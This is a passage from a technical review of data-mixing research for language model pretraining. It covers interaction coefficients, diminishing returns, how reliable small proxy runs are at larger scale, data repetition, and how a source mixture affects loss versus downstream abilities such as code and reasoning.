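The coefficient depends only on how the two sources perform separately. They will appear to complement each other if one is much better than the other for the test text, but not if they are equally good.

A change of scale can also reverse the sign of an interaction. In the next example, the half-and-half mixture has a loss of exactly 2.568, so there is no interaction on the loss scale.

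| Scale | First source | Second source | Average | Half and half | Apparent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.14 | 2.57 | 2.57 | None |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 13.0 | Helpful |
| Logarithm of (loss − 2) | 0 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.57 | Harmful |

Researchers with the same data can disagree about whether two sources interact if they use different scales. Mao and Du analysed losses, while Hamidieh and colleagues modelled interactions as bonus tokens inside a power law, so their coefficients are not directly comparable.

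A blend that does better than either source alone does so in loss, in perplexity and on every other scale that keeps results in the same order. The mixtures of books and C4 web pages that Chen, Hu and colleagues tried came close to this, since adding more books eventually made the model worse at predicting books. The exponential law can't describe a loss that falls and then rises, because with two sources its predicted loss either always rises or always falls as one source's share grows. It explained only 56% of the variation in loss for this pair, compared with about 99% in their main experiments.

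Even so, this does not prove that books and web pages interact. Each source may have diminishing returns, so the last few percent of books add less than the first few percent of web pages.

### How diminishing returns imitate interactions

With only two sources, such as books and web pages, no experiment on mixtures can determine whether books lose value as their share grows or work better alongside web pages. The share of books determines the share of web pages, so both explanations describe the same curve.

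With more sources the explanations do differ, but Scheffé's model still confuses them. The shares add up to one, so 1 − *x*ᵢ is the total share of all the other sources, and therefore:

$$x_i(1 - x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} x_i x_j$$

The left side is the simplest term that adds diminishing returns for source *i* to a straight-line formula. The right side is a set of interactions between source *i* and every other source, all with the same coefficient. If extra web pages lower the loss by less and less, and the loss otherwise follows the straight-line formula, the fitted model will show web pages complementing every other source.

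This is a serious problem for the Pile-CC coefficients, because the target in *RegMix* was the validation loss on Pile-CC. Adding Pile-CC data probably has steeply diminishing returns on that loss, since a model learns more about web text from its first web pages than from later ones. In Mao and Du's model, the four largest coefficients all belong to pairs that include Pile-CC, and Pile-CC's seven strongest negative coefficients range from −1.78 to −2.62. A single diminishing-returns term could give all seven pairs a coefficient of about −2.1.

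The seven partners also have little in common except their size. They include court opinions, patents, code and medical abstracts, and by RegMix's listed sizes they are the seven largest sources after Pile-CC. The next three largest are Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and mathematics problems, which are also the next three partners that Mao and Du mention. The shares of large sources vary most from run to run, so a fit that penalises weak terms can detect the products of their shares with Pile-CC's share and will tend to drop the other products. Diminishing returns to Pile-CC would produce this pattern without any complementarity. The pattern is also consistent with real complementarity, which would be easiest to detect for large sources.

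The existing runs could help to separate interactions from diminishing returns without any new training. Mao and Du compared their pairwise model with a purely linear one, so their *F* of 6.51 shows that the surface curves, but not that the curvature belongs to particular pairs. A better comparison would first give each of the 17 sources a squared term, which captures diminishing returns, and then test whether the remaining 119 degrees of freedom in the pairwise model improve the fit.

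### Coefficients for rare sources

A fitted coefficient can also describe mixtures far from any that researchers tried. The coefficient for Enron emails is an extreme case, since they make up at most 0.9% of any of the 64 mixtures that RegMix lists for its larger models. RegMix does not list the mixtures for the 512 small runs used to fit the coefficients.

The interaction between a pair of sources depends on the product of their shares. The next table gives the largest product in any of the 64 mixtures, and that product multiplied by Mao and Du's coefficient. Neither paper includes these calculations.

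| Pair | Coefficient | Largest product of shares | Largest change in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC and arXiv papers | −2.62 | 0.107 | −0.28 |
| Mathematics problems and PubMed abstracts | +1.62 | 0.007 | +0.01 |
| NIH grant records and GitHub code | +1.45 | 0.011 | +0.02 |
| Mathematics problems and PubMed Central | +1.11 | 0.060 | +0.07 |

The interaction term with a coefficient of +1.62 never changes the predicted loss by more than about 0.01 in these mixtures, although the product of the two sources' proportions may have been somewhat larger in some of the 512 small runs. RegMix gave each small model a different mixture, so the data do not show how much the loss varies between two runs on the same mixture. If that variation is also about 0.01, the two largest positive coefficients could easily be noise.

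### Too few runs to estimate every pair

With 24 sources, the pairwise model has 300 coefficients, one for each source and one for each of the 276 pairs. Chen, Murray and colleagues found 3(*m* + 1) runs sufficient for the exponential formula, which gives 75 runs here. These can determine at most 75 independent combinations of the coefficients, leaving at least 225 undetermined. Even their swarm of 128 runs would leave at least 172 undetermined.

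A developer can still find a good mixture with so few runs, because good predictions do not require knowing every coefficient. Suppose there are three sources, A, B and C, and every run gives B and C equal shares. The results then depend on the sum of the coefficients for A with B and A with C, so values of −1 and −1 give the same predictions as −2 and 0, or −5 and +3. All three pairs lead to the same best share for A while B and C stay equal. The differences matter only if the developer gives B and C unequal shares, for example by dropping C because its licence has expired.

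In a broad mixture, the interaction between any two sources also has very little effect. With 24 equal shares, the product of any two shares is 1/576, so an interaction coefficient of −1 lowers the loss by only 0.0017. All 276 pairs together change the loss by 0.48 times their average coefficient, which can be large. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how much mixing sources helps overall, but does not need to know which pairs are responsible.

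A formula can have the wrong shape and still recommend a good mixture. The exponential law fitted badly for books and C4, but in one set of runs it recommended 17.6% books, close to the 20% that worked best when the mixtures were tried one by one. Chen, Hu and colleagues explain that the law failed near the extremes, where the average loss was high anyway.

Penalised regression can produce estimates from fewer runs than there are coefficients, but only by assuming that most pairs of sources do not interact. Mao and Du's penalised fit kept 63 of 136 pairs, which does not support that assumption. However, a penalty chosen for good predictions often keeps too many terms.

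### Evidence that sources affect each other

Negative coefficients have so far had simpler explanations, but positive ones would be harder to explain without an interaction. The formula derived earlier, −2(√*u* − √*v*)², can't be positive. If each source separately has diminishing returns, the loss of a half-and-half mixture is never above the average of its two sources' losses, so the coefficient can't be positive either. One reliable measurement of such a mixture with a loss above that average would therefore be evidence against both explanations, at least on the loss scale.

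Mao and Du's 12 positive coefficients come from a regression on random mixtures of many sources, not from half-and-half blends, so they do not provide such a measurement. The two largest are also poorly supported. The third largest, for mathematics problems with medical papers, has somewhat better support because some of the 64 listed mixtures contain a fair amount of both.

#### A search for pairwise effects during training

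Chen, Hu and colleagues looked for interactions directly. They trained models on arXiv papers, books and Stack Exchange, using ten mixtures for the first 2,000 steps. From each of the resulting models, they tried ten mixtures for the next 100 steps. They fitted their linear law to the changes in loss and, for each pair of sources, plotted its errors against the product of the two sources' shares. If two sources interacted, the errors would tend to rise or fall as this product grew. They found no consistent trend, though a few plots showed possible signs of a small effect, and they concluded that any interaction was probably small.

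The test was not very sensitive. Each plot had only ten points, and the linear law fitted to them had three coefficients. The 100-step stage was also short enough to hide most interactions, because each source changes the model only slightly over a few steps, and the combined effect of slight changes is almost exactly their sum. A Taylor expansion shows that for a short stage the separate effects grow in proportion to its length and the pairwise effects grow with its square, so halving the stage halves the separate effects but cuts the pairwise effects to a quarter. The plots support using a linear law to choose the proportions for the next 100 steps, but strong interactions could still build up over a whole run.

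#### Competition for capacity

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Rui Dai and Shuran Zheng) proposes a reason why sources can affect each other even if no two have any special relationship. The theory treats each source as a list of skills, ordered from most common to rarest, with frequencies that follow a power law. The first *H* are basic skills that all sources share, and each source's remaining skills are unique to it.

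A model has room for *N* skills in total. If it learns the first *q*ᵢ skills of source *i*, the skills it has missed add *c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ^(−*b*ᵢ) to the loss on that source. Training shares out the available room so as to minimise the loss on the whole mixture:

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_i x_i c_i q_i^{-b_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i (q_i - H) \le N - H, \quad q_i \ge H$$

A second term, which Dai and Zheng call noise, represents the need for enough examples of each skill. For a run of *D* tokens, the loss on source *i* is:

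$$L_i \approx c_i q_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D x_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here *E*ᵢ is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. They derive this formula for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and then test whether it also describes language models.

Only the first term links the sources. The noise term depends on source *i*'s own share, so it is a case of diminishing returns and would create apparent interactions in Scheffé's model.

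The first term creates a different pattern, which the paper does not point out. In the simplest case, with every *b* equal to 1, every *c* equal and *N* large, each source gets capacity in proportion to the square root of its share. Suppose half the mixture and all of the test text are web pages. If the other half of the mixture is code, web pages get half of the model's capacity. If the other half is a quarter code and a quarter legal text, web pages get only 41%, and the loss from missing web skills is 21% higher. Code and legal text together take more capacity than the same amount of either one, because each has its own common, valuable skills.

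In this simple case, the theory predicts positive coefficients for pairs that do not include the target source and negative ones for pairs that do. Mao and Du's largest coefficients fit this prediction. The four strongest negative ones all involve Pile-CC, and none of the three largest positive ones do. But 51 pairs in their model have negative coefficients, and Pile-CC can belong to at most 16 pairs, so at least 35 of the 51 do not include it. Competition for capacity alone does not explain those. Perhaps the other sources also teach specialised skills that help with web text, contrary to the theory's assumption. Or many of the 35 negative coefficients may come from diminishing returns and the difficulty of estimating so many terms.

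Dai and Zheng also tested a version of their formula without the noise term on RegMix's 64 larger models. This version, which has only capacity competition and 51 coefficients, had an average relative error of 2.06%, compared with 1.5% for the full formula and 2.2% for the additive law. Ge and colleagues' formula, which uses only a source's own share, had an error of at least 3.0%. Its higher error is decent evidence that the rest of the mixture matters.

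It is weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why it matters. The additive law had to estimate 35 coefficients for each test text from fewer than 64 models, so a simpler formula had an advantage whatever the mechanism. Dai and Zheng also generated artificial data in which up to 40% of the specialised skills could belong to more than one source. Their formula still fitted well, although it assumes no such overlap. It is therefore more useful for prediction, but we cannot tell from a good fit whether two sources teach overlapping skills.

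### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test could use four sources, such as mathematics, code, books and legal text, and measure the loss on a fifth kind of text. Researchers would train models on each source alone and on all six half-and-half pairs. Using five random seeds for each mixture at each of two model sizes would require 100 small runs. Each source would need enough text to fill a run without repetition.

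The runs on single sources and pairs would give every pair coefficient without extrapolation. Researchers could then test whether the exponential law explains these coefficients by checking whether the interactions disappear on the law's logarithmic scale.

The half-and-half mixtures also allow a test that none of these papers reports. Researchers would compare two sums of losses:

$$L_{\text{maths+code}} + L_{\text{books+law}} \quad \text{and} \quad L_{\text{maths+books}} + L_{\text{code+law}}$$

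Suppose four sources are paired into equal mixtures in two different ways, and the losses of the two mixtures are added for each pairing. Each source appears once in each sum, with a share of one half. If each source affects the loss only through its own share, the two sums must be equal, however quickly its returns diminish. A difference would mean that a source's effect depends on which source it is mixed with. If both mixtures in one sum also have lower losses than both mixtures in the other, no change in the scale used to measure loss could remove the interaction.

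Researchers can repeat the runs with different seeds to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. If runs on the same mixture have a standard deviation of about 0.01, then with five seeds per mixture the difference between the two sums would have a standard error of about 0.009. A pair coefficient of −0.1, which is tiny compared with those in Mao and Du's model, would change the difference by 0.025, so researchers would probably notice it.

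The second model size would help test Dai and Zheng's explanation. In their theory, the loss from missing skills falls as a model grows, so interactions caused by competition for capacity should weaken. If code helps because it draws on the same reasoning as mathematics, there is no obvious reason for that effect to weaken as the model grows.

Leaving sources out entirely could still give misleading results, since Chen, Hu and colleagues found that their linear law failed when a share reached zero. To avoid this, researchers could repeat the comparison using mixtures with 40% from each source in the chosen pair and 10% from each of the others. The comparison would still be valid because each source would have the same shares in both sums. However, the effect of an interaction would be only about a third as large, so detecting it equally well would take nearly eight times as many runs.

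## Whether small experiments predict large training runs

Most of the methods described so far use small training runs to choose a mixture for a large one, and researchers disagree about how far to trust those runs. *RegMix* and Mao and Du assume that mixtures keep their ranking as models grow, which Chen, Miao and colleagues call rank invariance. But *AutoScale* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) argue that the best mixture changes with scale. If so, a mixture chosen using a small model would be wrong for a large one, even if the experiment were flawless.

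Part of the disagreement arises because "scale" covers several changes at once. Between a proxy run and the final run, the model gets more parameters and trains on more tokens, small sources repeat more often, and engineers usually retune the training settings. Most experiments have varied only one or two of these.

### How small a proxy can be

Chen, Murray and colleagues trained proxy models with 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters on the same mixtures as a set of 1-billion-parameter models. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter. The rank correlation with the large models was 0.73 for the 1-million-parameter proxies and 0.896 for the 30-million-parameter ones, and proxies with 15 million or more parameters all did about equally well. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 1-million-parameter proxies put about 77% of pairs of mixtures in the right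 order and the 30-million-parameter ones about 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This result and *RegMix* agree that 15 million parameters can be enough. The "1M" models in *RegMix* really had about 15 million parameters, and they trained on a billion tokens instead of about 100 million. They produced formulas that ranked 1-billion-parameter models with a correlation of up to 0.97.

The required proxy size may depend on what the developer wants the model to do. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that researchers have validated tiny proxies only for simple general abilities, and that these proxies become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they have had too little training. The 0.896 correlation is for the average over 52 tasks, which include both subjects, so it could hide a poor ranking on some of them.

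### How the learning rate changes the ranking

Chen, Murray and colleagues trained all their 1-billion-parameter models with the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that in companies one team chooses the data and another then tunes the training settings to suit it. The developer therefore needs to know which data gives the best model after tuning, and proxy runs with a single fixed setting may not show that.

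The study tested this with more than 20,000 training runs on 23 data recipes, using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Ten of the recipes were mixtures of sources from the Pile. The rest were existing web corpora or web text filtered and deduplicated in different ways, so the study covers data selection in general, not only the proportions of each source.

In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a web corpus called DCLM than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At a slightly higher learning rate, it did better with the deduplicated version. A practitioner might reasonably have picked either learning rate.

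A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in the loss on the test text is approximately:

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, b$$

*a* measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and *b* measures how much the loss's curvature reduces the benefit of a long step. Both depend on the training data. Suppose data A has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 20, and data B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 10. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.0090 against 0.0085), but at η = 0.03, B lowers it more (0.0225 against 0.0210).

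At a very small learning rate only *a* matters, so Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. With standard rates, the rank correlation between their proxies and a larger model was below 0.75. With rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. A team that shortlisted a few recipes using proxies trained at standard rates could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe, even after tuning the large model for each shortlisted recipe.

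Their figure for standard settings is worse than the 0.896 from Olmix, but the two tests differ. Olmix compared mixtures of topics from one web corpus and did not tune the large model separately for each mixture. Its result shows that rankings carry over from small models to large ones when the training settings are fixed in advance, which is an easier test.

Using a tiny learning rate also has drawbacks. The model learns much less, so its loss mostly reflects how closely the training data resembles the test text. If the test text is a poor guide to what the developer wants, the ranking of data recipes will be too. The method still looks like a good way to rank recipes, but it is likely to hide interactions between sources, such as any benefit from combining code and mathematics, because these come from the same higher-order effects that it suppresses.

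All of these runs made only one pass over their data. Wang and colleagues leave repeated data to future work, although repetition can distort small experiments far more than the learning rate does.

### Repetition mismatch

A large run uses up small sources that a proxy run barely touches. The number of repetitions is:

$$\text{repetitions} = \frac{\text{training tokens} \times \text{share}}{\text{tokens in the source}}$$

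Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of textbooks and makes them 10% of the training data. A proxy run of 10 billion tokens goes through the textbooks once, while a final run of a trillion tokens goes through them 100 times. The proxy run therefore gives no information about the effect of the other 99 passes.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how badly this misleads developers. They mixed WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens, with a web crawl large enough never to repeat. They tried shares of WikiText in steps of about five percentage points to find the one that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText articles. The short runs used the same model size as the full run and differed only in length of training.

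They fix this by shrinking the source in proportion to the run. A proxy run with one-sixteenth of the tokens also gets only one-sixteenth of WikiText, so any given share of WikiText is repeated as many times as in the full run. The table gives the best shares for their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters. The repetition counts come from the formula.

| Training tokens | Best WikiText share, whole source available | Repetitions | Best WikiText share, source shrunk to match | Repetitions |
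|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |

A developer who ran only the shortest experiment with the whole source would choose to train the model only on WikiText, which would mean 32 passes over the same articles in the full run. The best share in the full run is 15%, so that prediction is off by 85 percentage points. With the shrunken source, the shortest experiment predicts 5%, which is off by 10 points. When the researchers used medical abstracts from PubMed instead of WikiText, the error was 70 points with the whole source and 15 points with the shrunken one.

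An error of 0.10 is larger than it sounds, since 5% is only a third of the best share, 15%. In the full run, even 10% WikiText did measurably worse than 15%. Still, the developer replaced an absurd answer with a usable one by running a single experiment that took little compute.

The method failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Its shortest experiment was wrong by 0.55 when the source was shrunk and by 0.25 when it wasn't. In the full run, this model needed about 24 passes over WikiText to perform best. One-sixteenth of WikiText is only about 7 million tokens, which Zhou and colleagues think was too little for the model to learn from.

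Shrinking the source also stopped helping once the developer could afford several training lengths. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model on WikiText, the errors were:

| Training lengths used | Cumulative tokens, relative to one full run | Error, whole source | Error, shrunken source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.052 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.014 | 0.109 |

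These percentages count only one run at each length. Finding the best share at a given length takes several runs, so the actual percentages for either method are several times as large.

The whole-source method improves suddenly with two lengths because it then fits a trend to the best number of repetitions, whereas with one length it carries over the best share. As the training tokens doubled from 234 to 468 million, the best number of repetitions rose from 2.0 to 2.8, a factor of 1.4. The full run is four doublings above 234 million tokens, so the trend gives 2.0 × 1.4⁴ = 7.7 repetitions, or a share of 0.24. This is 0.09 above the best share, which matches the reported error. The method therefore takes repetition into account once it has two points, although it is described as lacking repetition control.

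A developer with only the shortest whole-source experiment could use an even simpler method and repeat the source 2.0 times in the full run, as in that experiment. This gives a share of about 6%, which is also wrong by 0.09. For PubMed, the same method would be wrong by 0.14, about as accurate as shrinking the source. The results are strong evidence against copying a scarce source's share from a short run to a long one, but weaker evidence that shrinking the source is the best alternative.

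The best share of a source can still depend on model size when the small experiment matches the full run's repetitions. For the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 75% for the 30-million-parameter model, 35% at 124 million, 20% at 345 million, and 15% at both 757 million and 1.17 billion. All five models had the same source and the same number of tokens, so a given share meant the same number of repetitions for each. A developer who used the 30-million-parameter model as a proxy for the largest one would choose five times the best share of WikiText.

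### How much repetition to allow

Developers also need to know how many passes over a scarce source are worthwhile. A common rule of thumb is four, because Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new data. Their models trained only on the repeated dataset, whereas a model trained on a mixture also sees new text from other sources between repeats.

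*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, by Anastasiia Sedova and colleagues at Apple, reports more than 2,000 training runs that combined a scarce target source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with plentiful general text. The researchers measured each model's loss on the target. The best number of times to repeat the target data reached 15 to 20. It rose with the length of training and fell with the size of the model.

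One of their examples shows why the best number of repetitions is easier to carry over to a larger model than the best share. With 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters but only 1.9% for one with 539 million. They trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger model saw over five times as much text. At the best share, both models saw the German text roughly 20 times.

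Their law builds on the idea that each repeat is worth less than the one before. If the source has *D*ₜ unique tokens and the run repeats it *r* times, it counts as this many fresh tokens:

$$D_t\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The fitted constant *r*₁ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If *r*₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 fresh ones, 16 passes would be worth 8.8, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11. The law then multiplies this amount by a constant for how useful target text is compared with general text, and adds the tokens of general text to get the effective data, *D*_eff. For one model size, the predicted loss on the target is:

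$$L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

Here *h* is the scarce source's share of the mixture, and the last term is a penalty for making that share too large. A longer version of the law includes the model's size.

The law can't describe a run that gets worse as it continues. With a fixed share, more training always increases the effective data, so the predicted loss can only fall. In the experiments, however, the loss on a heavily repeated source first fell and then rose as the model overfitted. The law can still help a developer choose a share for a given length of training.

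Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each run and predicted the second half. It explained 95% of the variation in loss for German and 88% for mathematics, in a measure that gave more weight to runs with heavy repetition. A version that treated repeats as new text explained 78% for both. The law's advantage was smaller when they fitted it to smaller models and predicted the largest one. It then explained 65% for German, against 59% for the other version, and 73% against 71% for mathematics. Predicting the effect of model size was harder than predicting the effect of more training.

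They also calculated how much training a developer would waste by using each law's predicted best share instead of the actual best share. The median was 88% of tokens for the law that ignored repetition and 26% for their law, which would still be expensive in a large run.

Repetition can also reverse the ranking of sources. Another experiment compared bands of web documents ordered by quality. Early in training, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles worked best. After about 5 billion tokens, a larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles overtook them, because repetition had used up more of the smaller band's value. Someone choosing a band from a proxy run of 3 billion tokens would therefore have picked the wrong one for a run of 30 billion.

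Chen, Murray and colleagues handle repetition more simply, by putting a cap on each source's share. If source *j* has *N*ⱼ tokens and the final run will use *R*, the cap is:

$$p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

They set *k* to 4, so in a run of 6 trillion tokens, a source of 100 billion tokens could supply at most 400 billion, or 6.7% of the mixture.

They tested where in the procedure to apply the cap. The best result, 0.765 bits per byte, came from letting the proxy runs use any mixture and applying the cap only when choosing the final one. Applying it to the proxy runs as well gave 0.786, probably because the formulas were then fitted to a narrower range of mixtures. Applying it to the proxy runs alone gave 0.775 and did not keep the final mixture within the limit. The value of *k* also affected the result considerably. As they relaxed the cap, the recommended share of web pages about software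 development rose and the share of literature fell, which suggests that literature had partly been a substitute for better sources that had reached the cap.

These experiments don't test whether four passes over a source is the right limit. The caps were set for a run of 6 trillion tokens, but the test models were trained on 100 billion. In a run that short, a mixture that meets the caps uses at most 6.7% of any source, so no data had to be repeated.

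Apple's higher limit doesn't show that four is too strict either. Its models had at most 805 million parameters, larger models did best with fewer repetitions, and the experiments measured only the loss on the scarce source. A developer who wants a good average over many tasks also has to consider the other data that the repeats displace. A limit of four is a cautious default, and there is a decent case for relaxing it when one small source matters a lot and most of the mixture isn't repeated.

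### Rankings, best mixtures and effect sizes

The best mixture may still change with the length of the training run when no data is repeated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Using a 774-million-parameter model, Kang and colleagues optimized one mixture of seven sources for a run of 0.3 billion tokens and another for a run of 1.2 billion. They then tested both mixtures at both lengths, measuring perplexity (lower is better).

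| Mixture | Perplexity at 0.3 billion tokens | Perplexity at 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, fitted at 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| Kang and colleagues, fitted at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Kang and colleagues, fitted at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of their two mixtures had the lower loss at the training length they had chosen it for, but only by about 0.004. When Zhou and colleagues repeated some of their runs with different random seeds, the loss varied by up to 0.0035 with the whole source and 0.0085 with a shrunken one, so the reversal could easily be noise. Even if it is real, a developer who used the mixture from the shorter run would get about 90% of the available improvement over equal shares.

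*AutoScale* gives a plausible reason why the best mixture drifts slowly as the token budget grows. It assumes that each source's contribution to the loss falls as a power of the number of tokens from that source, and that some sources lose their value faster than others. The best number of tokens from each source then grows by its own constant factor from one budget step to the next. Suppose the best mixture for 1 billion tokens has 0.5 billion each from Wikipedia and web pages, and the best for 2 billion has 0.8 billion from Wikipedia and 1.2 billion from web pages. Applying the same factors of 1.6 and 2.4 again gives 1.28 and 2.88 billion, the best mixture for 4.16 billion tokens. Wikipedia's share falls from 50% to 40% to 31%. In the experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers lost share as the budget grew, while broad web text gained it.

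Their extrapolated mixture had a perplexity of 21.1 at 3 billion tokens, compared with 21.7 for both DoReMi and RegMix. But they didn't compare it with their own small-scale mixture without extrapolation, so the gain may come from their formula and not from allowing for scale. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that Aioli usually improved weights learned in shortened runs, but this result is similarly ambiguous, since Aioli could have been correcting poor weights as well as outdated ones.

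Li and colleagues provide better evidence that model size matters. They studied the late stage of pretraining, when developers switch to smaller amounts of better data, and compared three model sizes on a mixture of mathematics and factual text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For factual text, the ratio was 4.3. Larger models therefore gained relatively more on facts. Under a law fitted to such results, the recommended share of factual text rises as the model grows, while the shares of mathematics and code fall.

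They tested the mixture their law recommended on a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any one token. The average benchmark score was 0.496 for a mixture chosen by hand, 0.514 for one optimised on small models, and 0.532 for their law's mixture. Copying the small-model mixture thus gave half of the law's improvement over the hand-chosen one. The differences varied by benchmark. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the copied mixture scored 0.450 and their law's mixture 0.451, while the exponential law's mixture scored 0.353.

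Copying a mixture from a smaller model to a larger one works better when the two are close in size. *MergeMix* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose a mixture for a 16-billion-parameter model, and that mixture beat a hand-tuned one. However, the larger model was only twice the size, and no mixture was optimised on it directly, so we can't tell how much better another mixture could have done.

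Small experiments most reliably predict the ranking of clearly different mixtures, provided that the proxy model is not too small and that repetition and the learning rate do not distort the comparison. They are much less reliable for ranking close competitors. In Olmix, a mixture chosen using formulas fitted to groups of tasks beat one chosen using a single overall formula at 30 million parameters, but narrowly lost to it at 1 billion. The exact best mixture is therefore worth re-estimating at larger sizes where possible. Li and colleagues found that developers get the most from a fixed budget for this by concentrating runs on the smallest and largest models the budget allows, with fewer in between.

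Small experiments are worst at predicting the size of an improvement. In the table above, RegMix's mixture beat equal shares by 1.48 points of perplexity at 0.3 billion tokens but by only 0.25 at 1.2 billion. Some of this is because perplexity falls as training continues, but the advantage in loss also shrank, from 0.031 to 0.009. The mixture that Kang and colleagues chose at the same small scale kept nearly all of its advantage, so reducing both small-scale advantages by the same proportion would not have predicted both results. A high rank correlation doesn't rule out such shrinkage, because it would stay at 1 even if every difference between mixtures shrank to a tenth of its size. Coefficients from small runs may also change with scale. Mao and Du's −2.62 for web pages with scientific papers describes models of about 15 million parameters and may be quite different for a model a thousand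 times larger.

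## Whether mixture experiments reveal what a model can do

Most mixing laws predict loss. Chen, Miao and colleagues define the best mixture as the one that gives the lowest loss on held-out text, and they list poor transfer from one objective to another among the field's open problems. Developers usually care about abilities, such as writing a working program or answering a history question, so a mixture chosen for its loss will help them only if those abilities improve as loss falls.

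### How loss and accuracy come apart

As a model's loss on a test falls, its accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, fit a curve of this form:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is roughly the score from guessing, *a* is the most the score can rise above that, and *L*₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest. Suppose that on a test with four options, *b* is 25%, *a* is 60%, *k* is 10 and *L*₀ is 0.8. Lowering the loss from 1.20 to 1.15 raises accuracy by 0.7 points, while lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 raises accuracy by 7 points. Small proxy models are often on the flat part of the curve.

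Loss can also fall without changing accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer 0.33. With more text about the question's subject in its training data, those probabilities might become 0.35 and 0.40. The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model still picks the wrong one.

On tests that require a long answer to be entirely correct, a model's score stays near zero until its accuracy on each step is high and then rises quickly, even though its loss per step falls smoothly. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it solves about 1% of problems. At 0.9 it solves 12%, and at 0.95 it solves 36%.

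A further problem is that a mixture can improve one ability and damage a similar one, which an average over tests hides. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and curated text, and gave them 20 tests. Scores on the tests of common sense were negatively correlated on average at both sizes, so mixtures that helped with one test tended to hurt others. With nine mixtures, the correlation between two tests has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any particular pair. In the same study, switching from ordinary web pages to a corpus filtered for educational value raised accuracy on tests of logical entailment by 5.0 points in the small models but lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones.

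### Changing the share of code

Code is the source whose effect on other abilities researchers have studied most. In work first posted in 2024, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the mixture. Reasoning in ordinary language, averaged over a set of benchmarks, was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code. It held up until 75% and was 18.3% lower with nothing but code. Knowledge of the world got worse throughout, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. (All these changes are relative to the score without code.)

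Programming scores rose with every increase in the proportion of code. Aryabumi and colleagues call the rise linear, but the score was zero without code and only 2.6 times as high at 100% code as at 25%. A linear rise would have made it four times as high, so returns diminished here too.

Their best-known figure, an 8.2% improvement in reasoning, comes from a different experiment, in which a model trained first on half code and half text and then mostly on text. It also scored about 4% higher than a text-only model on world knowledge, although code had reduced such knowledge in the sweep. Another model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion that were 90% text and 10% code, so code made up 55% of its training data. It did 8.8% better at reasoning than the text-only model. The order of training evidently matters as well as the overall share of code, and none of the mixing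 laws fitted to whole runs has a term for order.

Code replaced text in the sweep, so the loss of knowledge could mean that code does harm or merely that the model read less text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used two designs to separate these explanations. They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for each mixture. In the *competitive* design, every run had 132 billion tokens and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the *additive* design, every run had 132 billion tokens of text, and code came on top. If code makes up a fraction *m* of the mixture, the total is:

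$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{132\text{ billion}}{1 - m}$$

At 50% code, the training run totals 264 billion tokens. Longer training could improve a model whatever the extra tokens contain, so the researchers also trained text-only models for the same total lengths.

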